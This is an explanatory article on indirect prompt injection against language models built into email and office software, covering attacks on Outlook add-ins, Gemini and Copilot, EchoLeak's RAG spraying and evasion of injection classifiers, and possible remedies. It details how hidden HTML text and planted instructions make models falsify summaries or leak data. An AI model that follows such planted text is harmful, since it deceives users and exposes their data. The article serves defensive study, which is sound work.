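# When one application calls another: the security of generative AI components invoked by other software

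## How an application calls a language model, and who controls what the model reads

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people first used such models in chat windows, where they typed their own questions. Software companies have since built them into ordinary programs, such as email clients that offer to summarise long messages and marketplaces that condense customer reviews. In these products, the user presses a button or types a short request, and the program composes the text that goes to the model.

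The *host application* is the program the user is working in, such as the email client. The *AI component* is the language model and the service around it, which receives the host's request and returns text or a request for an action. Much of the security problem arises because the host application handles the developer's wording, the user's request and a stranger's email as separate items with separate origins, while the model receives them joined into one text.

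### Three arrangements

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and sorts deployed systems into three kinds. In a chatbot, the user types directly to the model and so has full control over the input, which the review treats as the feature that matters for security. In an integrated application, a program between the user and the model turns the user's input into a query, obtains the model's response, processes it and presents the result. In an agent, the model also chooses what to do next from a set of actions, such as querying a database, and the system keeps a memory of earlier steps. Agents act through *tool calls*, structured requests from the model that the host carries out, for instance to send an email with a given recipient and body.

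These kinds overlap. Moia and colleagues list "copilots" among integrated applications and then give Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent. Both descriptions are fair, since the same product may summarise a single message or search a whole mailbox. Chatbot users also have less than full control over the input. When someone copies a passage from a web page into a chat window, whoever wrote the page has written part of the input, and the review lists copied text as a route of attack on chatbots. This is routine in integrated applications, because the program does the copying and the user may never look at what it copied.

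### One request, from click to summary

In an invented example, a clerk at a small printing firm opens an email from a paper supplier. According to the email, invoice 4417, for £2,380, is due on 30 June. The email also gives a bank account for payment and quotes two earlier messages at the bottom. The clerk clicks "Summarise this message".

When the clerk clicks the button, the host application records the click, the open message and the clerk's account. The clerk types nothing, because the button stands in for a sentence that a developer wrote months earlier.

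The host then fetches the message from the mail server, using the clerk's permissions. It gets back more than the screen shows, including the sender's full address, the body in HTML (the markup language of web pages) and the entire quoted exchange. Some products also add related material, such as a purchase order that a colleague filed in May. This automatic selection of stored messages or files is called *retrieval*. Microsoft's training material on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, describes a step called grounding, in which Copilot adds text from files or other content to the user's prompt. Copilot draws only on data that the user already has permission to open. That rule determines whether the clerk may read the invoice, but not whether the supplier who wrote it should be able to influence what the assistant does.

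The host, or the service behind it, then fills the gaps in a template. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes the usual pattern for an application that summarises email, which joins a fixed instruction and the user's messages end to end. The filled template and any earlier turns of the conversation make up the *context*, which is all the text that the model receives for one call.

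The service converts the context into tokens and runs the model, which generates its reply one token at a time, predicting each from everything before it. The reply is then processed. For Copilot, according to Microsoft, this stage includes further retrieval, security and privacy checks, and generating commands for the application. A simple summariser might only tidy the formatting.

Last, the host displays a line above the message: the supplier requests £2,380 for invoice 4417 by 30 June. This step can have effects beyond the screen, because a program that displays formatted text may turn an address into a link or fetch an image from a remote server.

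The clerk has seen only part of what went into the call.

| Part of the input | Who can write it | What the clerk sees of it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company that built the feature | Usually nothing |
| Request to summarise | The clerk chooses it; the developer worded it | The label on the button |
| Sender's name and subject line | The sender | Both, in the message header |
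| Visible body of the email | The sender | All of it, if the clerk reads the message |
| Hidden text in the body | The sender | Nothing |
| Quoted earlier messages | Their authors, and the sender, who can alter the quotation | Often a collapsed block |
| Purchase order added by retrieval | Anyone able to write or edit the stored file | A citation, or nothing |

The hidden text listed in the table requires only simple techniques. Microsoft (2025) mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters, and adds that a plain text file can carry an attack just as well.

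### What happens to origin when the host joins the parts

The input can be written as

x = i + r + d

where i stands for the developer's instructions, r for the user's request, d for the data, and the plus sign for placing one text after another. Researchers often use two terms instead of three. *PIShield* (2025), for example, divides a prompt into an instruction and data, and notes that the instruction may come from the user, the application provider or both. Keeping i and r apart is useful here because different people write them.

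Before the addition, the host application has i, r and d separately, along with the sender's address for an email, and it can act on that information. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes an optional control that keeps mail from external or untrusted domains out of Copilot's summaries and grounding. (DLP stands for data loss prevention, rules on how an organisation's information may be used.) The control does not depend on the model's judgement, because the excluded message never enters d. Microsoft began a preview in June 2026, leaves the control off by default, and plans general release for June 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros, in *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), judged the control a sensible addition with a few rough edges in the preview.

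In the invoice case, a clerk at a firm that switched the control on would get no summary, because the supplier is an outsider. The sender's domain is also only a rough guide to authorship, since a colleague can paste the supplier's words into an internal message.

Once i, r and d are joined into x, the text alone does not show who wrote which part, because many different triples produce the same x. For example, joining "pay by" to " 30 June" gives the same string as joining "pay by 30" to " June". Developers therefore add markers. Some put delimiters around the email, and others use role labels, which mark a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. OpenAI publishes a format for its open models in which software converts labelled messages into a single series of tokens. A conventional program could use reliable labels to recover the three parts exactly, provided that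 nobody could write a label inside d.

Unlike that program, a language model produces output that depends on the labels and everything else in the context at once. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels matter. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. Because only the labels varied, the probes could learn only how a label affects the model's internal state. The researchers then took text that users had typed in real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. The wording outweighed the label, and across four models the probes still registered the text as user text at 76 to 88% and as tool output at no more than 20%.

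The same measure also correlated with the models' behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The tests used open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Labels can still be useful. Microsoft classes the marking of outside text as a probabilistic defence, which means it makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. A label therefore cannot guarantee that an email will never change what the assistant does.

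### Trust boundaries and indirect prompt injection

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights or trustworthiness, and so need checking. The invoice crosses one when it passes from the internet into the firm's mail system, where a filter checks it for spam and malware. It crosses another when the clerk clicks and it passes from the mailbox into the model's context. The model's reply crosses a third when it passes back into the host, which displays it or, in an agent, acts on it.

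The filter at the first boundary tests whether a message is dangerous to a person or computer that opens it. An email can correctly pass that test and still cause problems at the second boundary, where its words help determine a program's output. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe this as content security turning into instruction security. In their view, the root cause is that natural language serves several purposes at once, including data, instruction and policy. They would have application logic outside the model label untrusted content and limit what it can authorise.

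*Untrusted content* here means any text in the context that someone other than the user or developer could have written. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in such content for a model to receive later while it is working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text on a web page for a search tool to retrieve, or email it to a victim whose mail client used a model. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, on applications they had built for the purpose, and on Bing's chat feature, which then ran on GPT-4. They also listed false summaries of other people's emails among the possible harms. By 2025 Microsoft counted indirect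 prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to it.

Not every influence of this kind is an attack. A useful summary of the invoice has to depend on the invoice, and if the supplier writes "urgent" in the subject line, the summary may well open with that word. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability when it leads to a security impact, such as a leak of the user's data or an action the user did not intend.

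A fraudster posing as the supplier in the invoice example could type a false account number into the email without planting any instructions for the AI component. Planted instructions add little to this fraud unless the component has something the fraudster lacks. The clerk may be more likely to believe a false statement in the component's summary than in the email. The component may also be able to read the rest of the mailbox or send mail in the clerk's name.

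### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security had a name for this situation, the confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

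No check had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, but could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its legitimate rights gets it to use them on their behalf. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are single objects that both refer to a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for a file he may write to, and could not make it write to the billing file just by knowing that file's name.

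An email assistant fits the pattern closely. The clerk can read the whole mailbox, while the supplier can only send messages to it. If text in the supplier's message leads the component to search the clerk's other email, the component uses the clerk's authority for the supplier's purpose, and every permission check passes.

Language models differ from Hardy's compiler in one respect that makes the problem worse. The compiler's programmers could tell which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and needed only a way to tell the operating system. A language model's reply arises from the whole context, so nobody can separate the part that acted for the clerk from the part that acted for the supplier. Natanzi and Tang ask for systems that record who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it. The host can record the authorisation exactly, but it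 is safest to assume that everything in the context had some influence.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Many developers compare this problem to an older one, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless website builds a query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data early and add a command. The standard fix is the parameterised query. The website gives the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's entries separately, so the database never interprets an entry as a command. The formula x = i + r + d resembles the way the careless website builds its query, so developers may expect a similar fix.

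In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, acknowledges that the two attacks are similar. His example is a recruiter's tool in which hidden text in a CV makes the model approve the candidate. But a database engine treats commands and values differently by design, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from a series of tokens. Training, marking and detection add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He proposes that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do with safeguards outside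 the model. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tests the comparison fairly directly. Handlebars is a common tool for filling templates. By default it escapes inserted text, rewriting certain characters so that a web browser will not treat them as markup. Rashidi planted instructions in the data slot, some with imitation role markers and some without, and ran 5,760 trials on four models with escaping on and off.

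Escaping helped where the SQL analogy predicts it should. It destroyed role markers made of angle brackets, and for one such format the success rate against GPT-4o mini fell from 56% to 12%. It left markers made of colons or heading signs intact, and the attacks that used them were unaffected. A more thorough escaping routine could destroy those markers too. But in the control condition, planted instructions written as ordinary sentences with no markers succeeded almost every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. In SQL, an entry that cannot break out of its slot is harmless, whereas these instructions took effect without leaving theirs.

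Claude Haiku 4.5, however, resisted the attacks almost entirely, with and without escaping, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of template. This is a real gain in practice, and it makes "no distinction" too strong a description of how such a model behaves. But Rashidi used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who can revise a message after each failure would be harder to resist. No attack success rate, even zero, can show that a model is safe against inputs nobody has thought of yet, as a parameterised query is.

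A database can store a visitor's surname without the surname affecting which command it runs, but a summariser's output is meant to depend on the text it is given. Better models would not remove this further difference. Even if a model never treated the supplier's words as instructions, the supplier would still decide much of what the summary contained, including anything false. The comparison is sound about the cause, since in both cases a program joins text from different parties and loses track of who wrote it. It is also sound about the value of fixing defaults early; by David C's account, websites needed roughly a decade of breaches to fix theirs. But it misleads developers who look for an equivalent of the parameterised query inside the prompt.

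### Four questions for any such system

The prompt cannot enforce the boundary, so a product's risk depends on what surrounds the model. Four questions help assess that risk.

1. Who can trigger the call? It may take a deliberate click by the user, or a link or an incoming message may be enough.
2. Who can write its input? The answer has to cover every part of the context, including text that the user never sees.
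3. What can the component reach? This includes the files and messages open to retrieval as well as any tool calls.
4. Where does its output go? A person may read it, a program may render or store it, or another system may act on it.

Suppose the printing firm can choose between two email clients. The first sends only the open message to the model and shows the model's output as plain text. The clerk triggers the call, the supplier writes most of the input, the component can reach only one email, which the supplier already knows, and the clerk reads the output. A malicious supplier could falsify the summary, but the clerk could catch this by reading the message. The second client lets the model search the mailbox and send replies without the clerk's approval. The clerk clicks the same button and the supplier writes the same email, but text planted in that email can now make the model search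 every message the firm has exchanged with the supplier's competitors and send what it finds to the supplier. Microsoft's drafting feature in Outlook falls between the two, because the user has to approve the text and send the email personally.

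## Email summaries that report text the reader cannot see

With the more limited of the printing firm's two email clients, the clerk can catch a false summary by reading the message. But this works only if the clerk and the model get the same text, and with HTML email they may not.

### How one email carries two texts

An HTML email contains words and styling rules for displaying them. A sender can hide a passage by setting its font size to zero, colouring it white on a white background or switching off its display. The reader cannot see the passage, but it remains in the file, so a program that fetches the email body for a summary adds the hidden words to the model's context with the rest. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested eight ways of hiding text, including comments in the page source, descriptions attached to images and labels meant for screen readers.

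Some programs strip out the markup and pass on only the words, which removes the evidence that a passage was invisible. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional servers and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display. They then had 13 models summarise affected pages in four formats. Compliance with the instructions was highest, at 8%, among smaller models given plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. A skilled attacker would probably do better, since 54 stock templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and site owners had planted many of them to confuse or detect automated visitors.

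Spammers hid text in emails before email summarisers existed. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes a phishing email that appeared to be in English but contained hidden French words to confuse Microsoft's language detection. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) describes a download button with invisible digits between the letters of its label. In both emails, the hidden text was noise meant to confuse a filter, but a language model can also interpret what hidden text means.

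### Forcepoint's test of an Outlook add-in

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, which measures what hidden text can do to an email summary. It describes an add-in for Outlook, Microsoft's email client, that sends the headers and body of the open message to a small service. The service joins them into one string and passes it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with a two-sentence instruction to summarise the email. The add-in displays whatever the model returns.

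Gibney prepared a clean and an injected version of one email. On screen they differed only by extra white space above the sign-off. The reader of the injected version saw 537 characters, but the model also received 472 characters of planted text, placed between two paragraphs in white type of size zero. The planted text was worded as the authoritative record and described the visible message as a superseded draft. It also instructed the summariser to mention neither the notice nor the draft. Outlook's composer strips most such styling, apart from white text on white. The styling survived when a program sent the message, and Outlook did not remove it on arrival.

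Gibney set four pass-or-fail outcomes in advance and ran each version ten times. All ten injected summaries gave a false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and a false date of 3 September 2026 at 14:00, neither of which appeared in any clean summary. They also all left out Diego Siciliani's name and the true deadline of 21 August, which were in all ten clean summaries. None of the injected summaries mentioned a second version or a contradiction, so a reader had no reason to go back to the email.

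Ten successes in ten runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gibney set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero. This made the runs close to one trial repeated ten times. Even ten independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, which would produce ten successes in a row about 5% of the time. The test used one message and one model, and the pipeline had none of the usual safeguards. It also didn't separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of including an instruction, so it doesn't show whether the same notice in visible type would have worked as well, or whether a hidden false amount would have worked without any instruction. Gibney states all of these limits. However, the security company ReversingLabs later reported him as saying that the measurement proves the attack works reliably in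 production conditions, which a laboratory pipeline without safeguards cannot show.

The result is more interesting because the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had resisted nearly all of Rashidi's fixed attacks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, likewise found that fixed attack templates planted in documents worked on it in only 17.9% of cases, but attackers who could revise their text after each failure raised the worst-case figure to 98.2%. Gibney's planted text may also have been easier to accept because it did not ask for a new task. It gave the model a reason to prefer one version of the email it was summarising over another.

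### The same weakness in Gemini and Copilot

Products on sale have safeguards that Gibney left out, but researchers have bypassed them. In July 2025 0din, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in AI products, published *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025). The post describes an attack on Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for Gmail and its office programs. An outside researcher hid an instruction in an email and disguised it as a message from an administrator. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's password had been compromised, with a telephone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so filters that look for those had nothing to detect. 0din rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but still needed each victim to request a summary and act on it. The post shows that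 the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published a month earlier, describes the company's defences: classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, removal of suspicious links from replies, confirmation before risky actions, and notices to users when a defence has been triggered. Removing links would not have helped against a telephone number, so the classifiers and reminders had to stop this attack. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails*, a Google spokesperson referred the news site Bleeping Computer to that post and said that some of the measures were still to come and that the company had no evidence of real attacks.

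Google now tells users that Gemini may decline to summarise messages if one of them contains malicious content, or may leave that content out. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that the company simulates attacks on Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. He says training has lowered the attacks' success rate but publishes no figures, and he does not expect Google to solve the problem permanently.

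Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw. In January 2026 the security company Permiso reported to Microsoft that text at the end of an email could influence Copilot's summary of it. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways of requesting the summary: the Summarise button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings program.

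When the email was short and the instruction blatant, Copilot detected the attempt and refused to summarise. The testers then added more business text around the instruction. The Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused, although it complied in some email clients. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's addition at the end. The testers used this to place a security alert with a link under an otherwise accurate summary. In some tests Copilot also put recent internal messages into the link, so an attacker could use the summary to steal data.

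Each of these interfaces makes its own call, although users may think of Copilot as one assistant. The host application controls how much of the message to send and in what form, which developer instructions to include, which filters to run and how to display the reply. A difference in any of these can determine whether an attack works, even if the model is the same. Permiso could observe only the results, so its tests do not show which difference mattered in Teams. Permiso also gives no run counts, and some of the variation may be due to chance. According to Permiso, Microsoft's investigation found that how certain clients handled formatting and links contributed.

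Tests with PDF files give firmer evidence that the text a model receives depends on how the file reaches it. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) sent test files to nominally the same models through developer interfaces, cloud services, web chat and local software. The same file produced different text, depending mainly on the software that converted it. A company that tests a model through one interface therefore learns little about what the model would receive through the others.

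Microsoft reproduced Permiso's findings within five days, began releasing fixes in February and finished on 11 March. Its public advisory, *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), rates the flaw "Important" and describes malicious emails that make Copilot present authoritative-looking phishing messages with links that lead to data theft or a malicious site. The advisory lists 20 affected apps, all for phones, tablets or Macs, which fits the finding about certain clients. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) records a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, no known exploitation, and Microsoft's judgement that exploitation was "less likely".

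Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the generative AI project at the security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that attackers were experimenting with indirect prompt injection, but that he had not seen it become a routine, large-scale technique in email.

### Why a warning in the summary panel is convincing

In the Gemini and Copilot demonstrations, the attacker could put text where the reader would not attribute it to the sender. A warning in a panel drawn by Outlook or Gmail looks like a notice from Microsoft or Google, even though the same warning at the bottom of a stranger's email would look like something the stranger wrote. Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw, told Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, that he was struck less by Copilot following the attacker's instructions than by how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's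 panel. This was his impression from testing, and Permiso did not measure how many people would click.

Experiments on ordinary summaries give it some support. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon and asked for their opinion after each new piece of information. Some participants read an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews, and the others read it after. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdict. On average, a summary shifted people's attitude 0.64 points toward its verdict on a five-point scale. The shift was about half a point larger when the summary came first. Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Trust in AI may add to the effect, since *AI summaries in online search influence users'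 attitudes* (2025) found summaries more persuasive among people who trusted AI more.

In the same experiment, people whose two sources conflicted moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary. This is encouraging for a case like Forcepoint's, because someone who then reads the email will find a different amount and deadline, and will probably believe the email. But choosing a dog leash for a friend differs greatly from clearing an inbox. The experiment made everyone read both sources, whereas an office worker uses a summary to avoid reading the message.

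Reading the email does not help in the same way against a false security alert. The alert appears to come from the company that runs the mail service, so a reader would not expect to find it in the supplier's message, and its absence there proves nothing. Figueroa recommends telling users that Gemini's summaries are never authoritative security alerts, and visually separating AI-written text from quoted material. The first recommendation gives readers a usable rule, provided that the host application shows its security alerts somewhere else. The second shows readers that the AI component produced the words, but they also need to know that a stranger could have supplied them.

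### Corrupting the task without replacing it

Many tests of prompt injection plant an instruction to do something unrelated to the user's request, such as sending a file to the attacker. Forcepoint's planted text instead put the wrong amount in the summary the user had requested. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this *task tampering* and present a benchmark to measure it.

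One definition of indirect prompt injection depends on the source's authority instead of the text's wording. Planted content counts if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer may describe the damage but not set the refund, so the claimed amount counts as injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage would count as misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

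The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in a company's office systems, a software project and an online marketplace. In each case the researchers kept the task, the attacker and the harmful result fixed, and varied the false belief that the planted text was meant to create in the agent. They wrote 1,343 attacks that each relied on one kind of false belief and 90 that combined several, and ran them on five models. The table gives average success rates for the single-belief attacks without a defence and with a filter that uses a language model to find and remove suspected injections before the agent reads them.

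| What the planted text targets | In the refund case | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A demand for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | An invented policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A threatened chargeback if the refund is lower | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | An invented minimum refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
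| The meaning of a record | A claim that the recorded sum omits an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | A false authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter removed most attacks on the goal, which look like the instructions that developers expect. It was much less effective against false facts and false readings of a record, which look like ordinary business correspondence. On the two models that the researchers examined closely, it completely removed 78 to 85% of attacks on the goal, but only 26 to 34% of the other two kinds.

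Without a defence, the average success rate across all the attacks was 17.0%. Marking outside text with delimiters reduced it only to 15.6%, and repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced it to 10.4%. Restricting which tools the agent may call reduced it only to 15.4%, because an agent that settles refunds has to be able to issue them, and the attack changed the amount within a permitted call.

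These rates come from agents with tools, and Zhang and colleagues paired every attack with a task that reached the targeted decision, so the rates cannot predict how often a summary will be wrong. The definition is more useful for email, though it takes some care to apply. A supplier is entitled to decide what its own email says. If the sender in Forcepoint's test had written €46,200 in visible type, an accurate summary would have repeated it, and any falsehood would have been misinformation. The hidden text instead made the summary report one of two versions and omit the other. The user had asked for a summary of the message, and the sender had no authority to substitute a different one.

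### Three remedies

Gibney's first recommendation is that the host pass the model only the text that the reader sees. This would have defeated Forcepoint's attack by cutting the input from 1,009 characters to 537, without any part of the pipeline having to judge whether a sentence was malicious. However, working out what the reader sees is difficult. Cisco Talos notes that legitimate emails sometimes contain several layouts and show the one that suits the screen, so the same message can display different text on a phone and a laptop. Text with a font size of one pixel is also practically invisible, but a check for a font size of zero would miss it.

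Attachments are harder to check. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) presents Prism, a tool that uses the rules of the Office file format to work out which text a person would see. Where the rules allow programs to display a file differently, Prism compares several programs and reports any disagreement. In a PDF, the instructions for drawing a letter are separate from the data that identifies it, so a page can show one word while software extracts another. Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text, and each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to at least 12. Several kinds involve no hidden text, so a program that deletes hidden text would not stop them.

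A host could avoid some of these problems by giving the model an image of the displayed page. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues instead turn all the extracted text, including hidden parts, into a black-on-white image. This defence relies on their finding that models are much less likely to follow instructions in an image than the same instructions in text. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced the worst-case success rate for planted instructions in documents from 98.2% to 10.7%. An image of the email as Outlook displays it should have the same effect on visible instructions and would omit the invisible ones. It would not protect against attacks designed for images, and it works only if the service uses images consistently. Liu and Ming found one web service that appeared to read short PDFs as images but was exposed to the extracted text when the documents were longer.

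Another approach is to block or flag messages that show signs of concealment. Wilson argued to ReversingLabs that this is much easier than recognising a malicious instruction, because a defender need only ask why an email contains a large amount of text that its recipient cannot see. In Forcepoint's email, 47% of the text was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes an existing detector, PhantomLint, that looks for differences between what a model receives and what a person sees in PDFs and web pages.

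But legitimate senders hide content too. Marketing emails conceal tracking images and unused layouts, and many hide a line of preview text that appears only in the inbox list. Cisco Talos found concealment far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, but a strict rule would still block newsletters. A looser rule that flags only large amounts of hidden text would miss a short passage, and an attacker may need only a few words to change an amount. The detector also has to cover every method of hiding text, and the PDF safety filters that Liu and Ming tested detected only some of them.

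The remaining option is to check the summary after the model has written it. The host can require a supporting passage from the email for each claim, show the reader that passage on request, and flag any claim that has none. In Forcepoint's attack, a search of the visible message for €46,200 would have found nothing. A false security alert would also be flagged, since no visible sentence supports it. The host must search the displayed text rather than the full HTML file, where the planted passage would support the false amount. An exact search works for amounts and dates, but most claims are paraphrases, and matching those to the email takes judgement, often from another language model.

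Links to passages also don't reveal omissions. A summary that leaves out the deadline of 21 August may still contain only claims that the email supports. To catch the omission, the host would have to check the email against the summary, for instance by listing every date and amount in the email and marking those that the summary lacks. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) adds that both cleaning and linking have drawbacks in ordinary use. Removing hidden content can discard something the user needed, and a component that may state only what it can attribute will answer fewer questions.

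None of the three remedies catches a false statement that the reader can see. If the supplier's email openly gives a fraudster's bank account, the number is in the displayed text, no styling conceals it, and the summary's link leads to a real sentence. Zhang and colleagues point out that detecting such a lie ordinarily takes independent evidence. For invoice 4417, that evidence is the account number the printing firm used when it last paid this supplier. The host application could compare the two numbers with a few lines of conventional code before the clerk reads the summary.

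## EchoLeak and ReLeak: how data left Microsoft 365 Copilot

When Permiso's testers had Copilot put internal messages into a link, the victim still had to click it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed on 11 June 2025, required no click. An outsider sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, displaying the answer caused the employee's browser to send private data towards the outsider's server.

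Security researchers call an attack *zero-click* when the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use of the product. The employee did have to use Copilot. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume a victim who at least occasionally asks it to summarise recent mail or find information about a project. The attacker also needed an *exit route*, any path by which data in the context can reach an outsider. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave some other way.

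Aim's chief technology officer told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to find the flaw. The researchers reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and said that no customers had been affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

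### How a stranger's email reached the context

Only an organisation's employees can query its Copilot. But Copilot retrieves information from the employee's mailbox as well as from stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, as Ravia (2025) points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Anyone who can email the employee can therefore write something that Copilot may later read.

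Copilot retrieves an attacker's email only if it seems relevant to the employee's question. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places it close to passages with similar meanings. They then fetch the passages nearest to the question, so an email about one subject would come up only when the employee asked about that subject. Ravia's team instead wrote a very long email, assuming the system would split it into chunks. Each chunk was disguised as a guide to a different staff matter, such as induction or leave, and repeated the same instructions. At the printing firm, a clerk who asked Copilot about holiday entitlement could have brought the email into the context without opening it.

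Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for systems that add retrieved text to a model's context. The team also considered a subtler method, in which an attacker covers more questions by including misspelled copies of a passage. Small spelling changes leave the passage intelligible to a language model but can change its embedding considerably. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a passage and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. The team could not choose the copies well because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and spraying without altered copies proved sufficient. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but does not say how often.

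The safeguard at this step was the permission check, which worked as designed because the clerk is allowed to read the clerk's own mail. Copilot had no rule for judging whether a stranger's email was a suitable source for a question about company policy, and according to Ravia, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack. A year later, Microsoft began previewing an optional control that addresses this step by keeping external mail out of Copilot's grounding.

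### How the instructions passed the classifier

Microsoft screens retrieved text with classifiers meant to keep indirect prompt injections, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), from reaching the model. Ravia's team got past the classifiers by addressing the instructions to the human recipient. The email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI, and it read like a request from one office worker to another.

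Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of realistic training examples, given how many subjects, tones and languages an injection can use. More examples would help, but a classifier that sees only the email would still have to judge it without knowing what else will be in the model's context. Colleagues often ask each other to copy a figure from one document to somewhere else. That request is harmless when emailed to a person who can decide whether to comply, but it may be dangerous when it reaches a model that also holds confidential files. The LLMail-Inject contest later measured how such classifiers perform against persistent attackers.

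### "LLM scope violation"

By now the context held both the attacker's email and the employee's private data. In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive item in that context, which could include the whole conversation so far, files and messages that Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names.

Reddy and Gujral write that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files. Ravia's account supports a narrower claim, that the employee's own question brought the files into the context and the attack took data from that context. An outsider could not browse the mailbox at will, although the employee's repeated questions over some weeks might have exposed a good deal of data.

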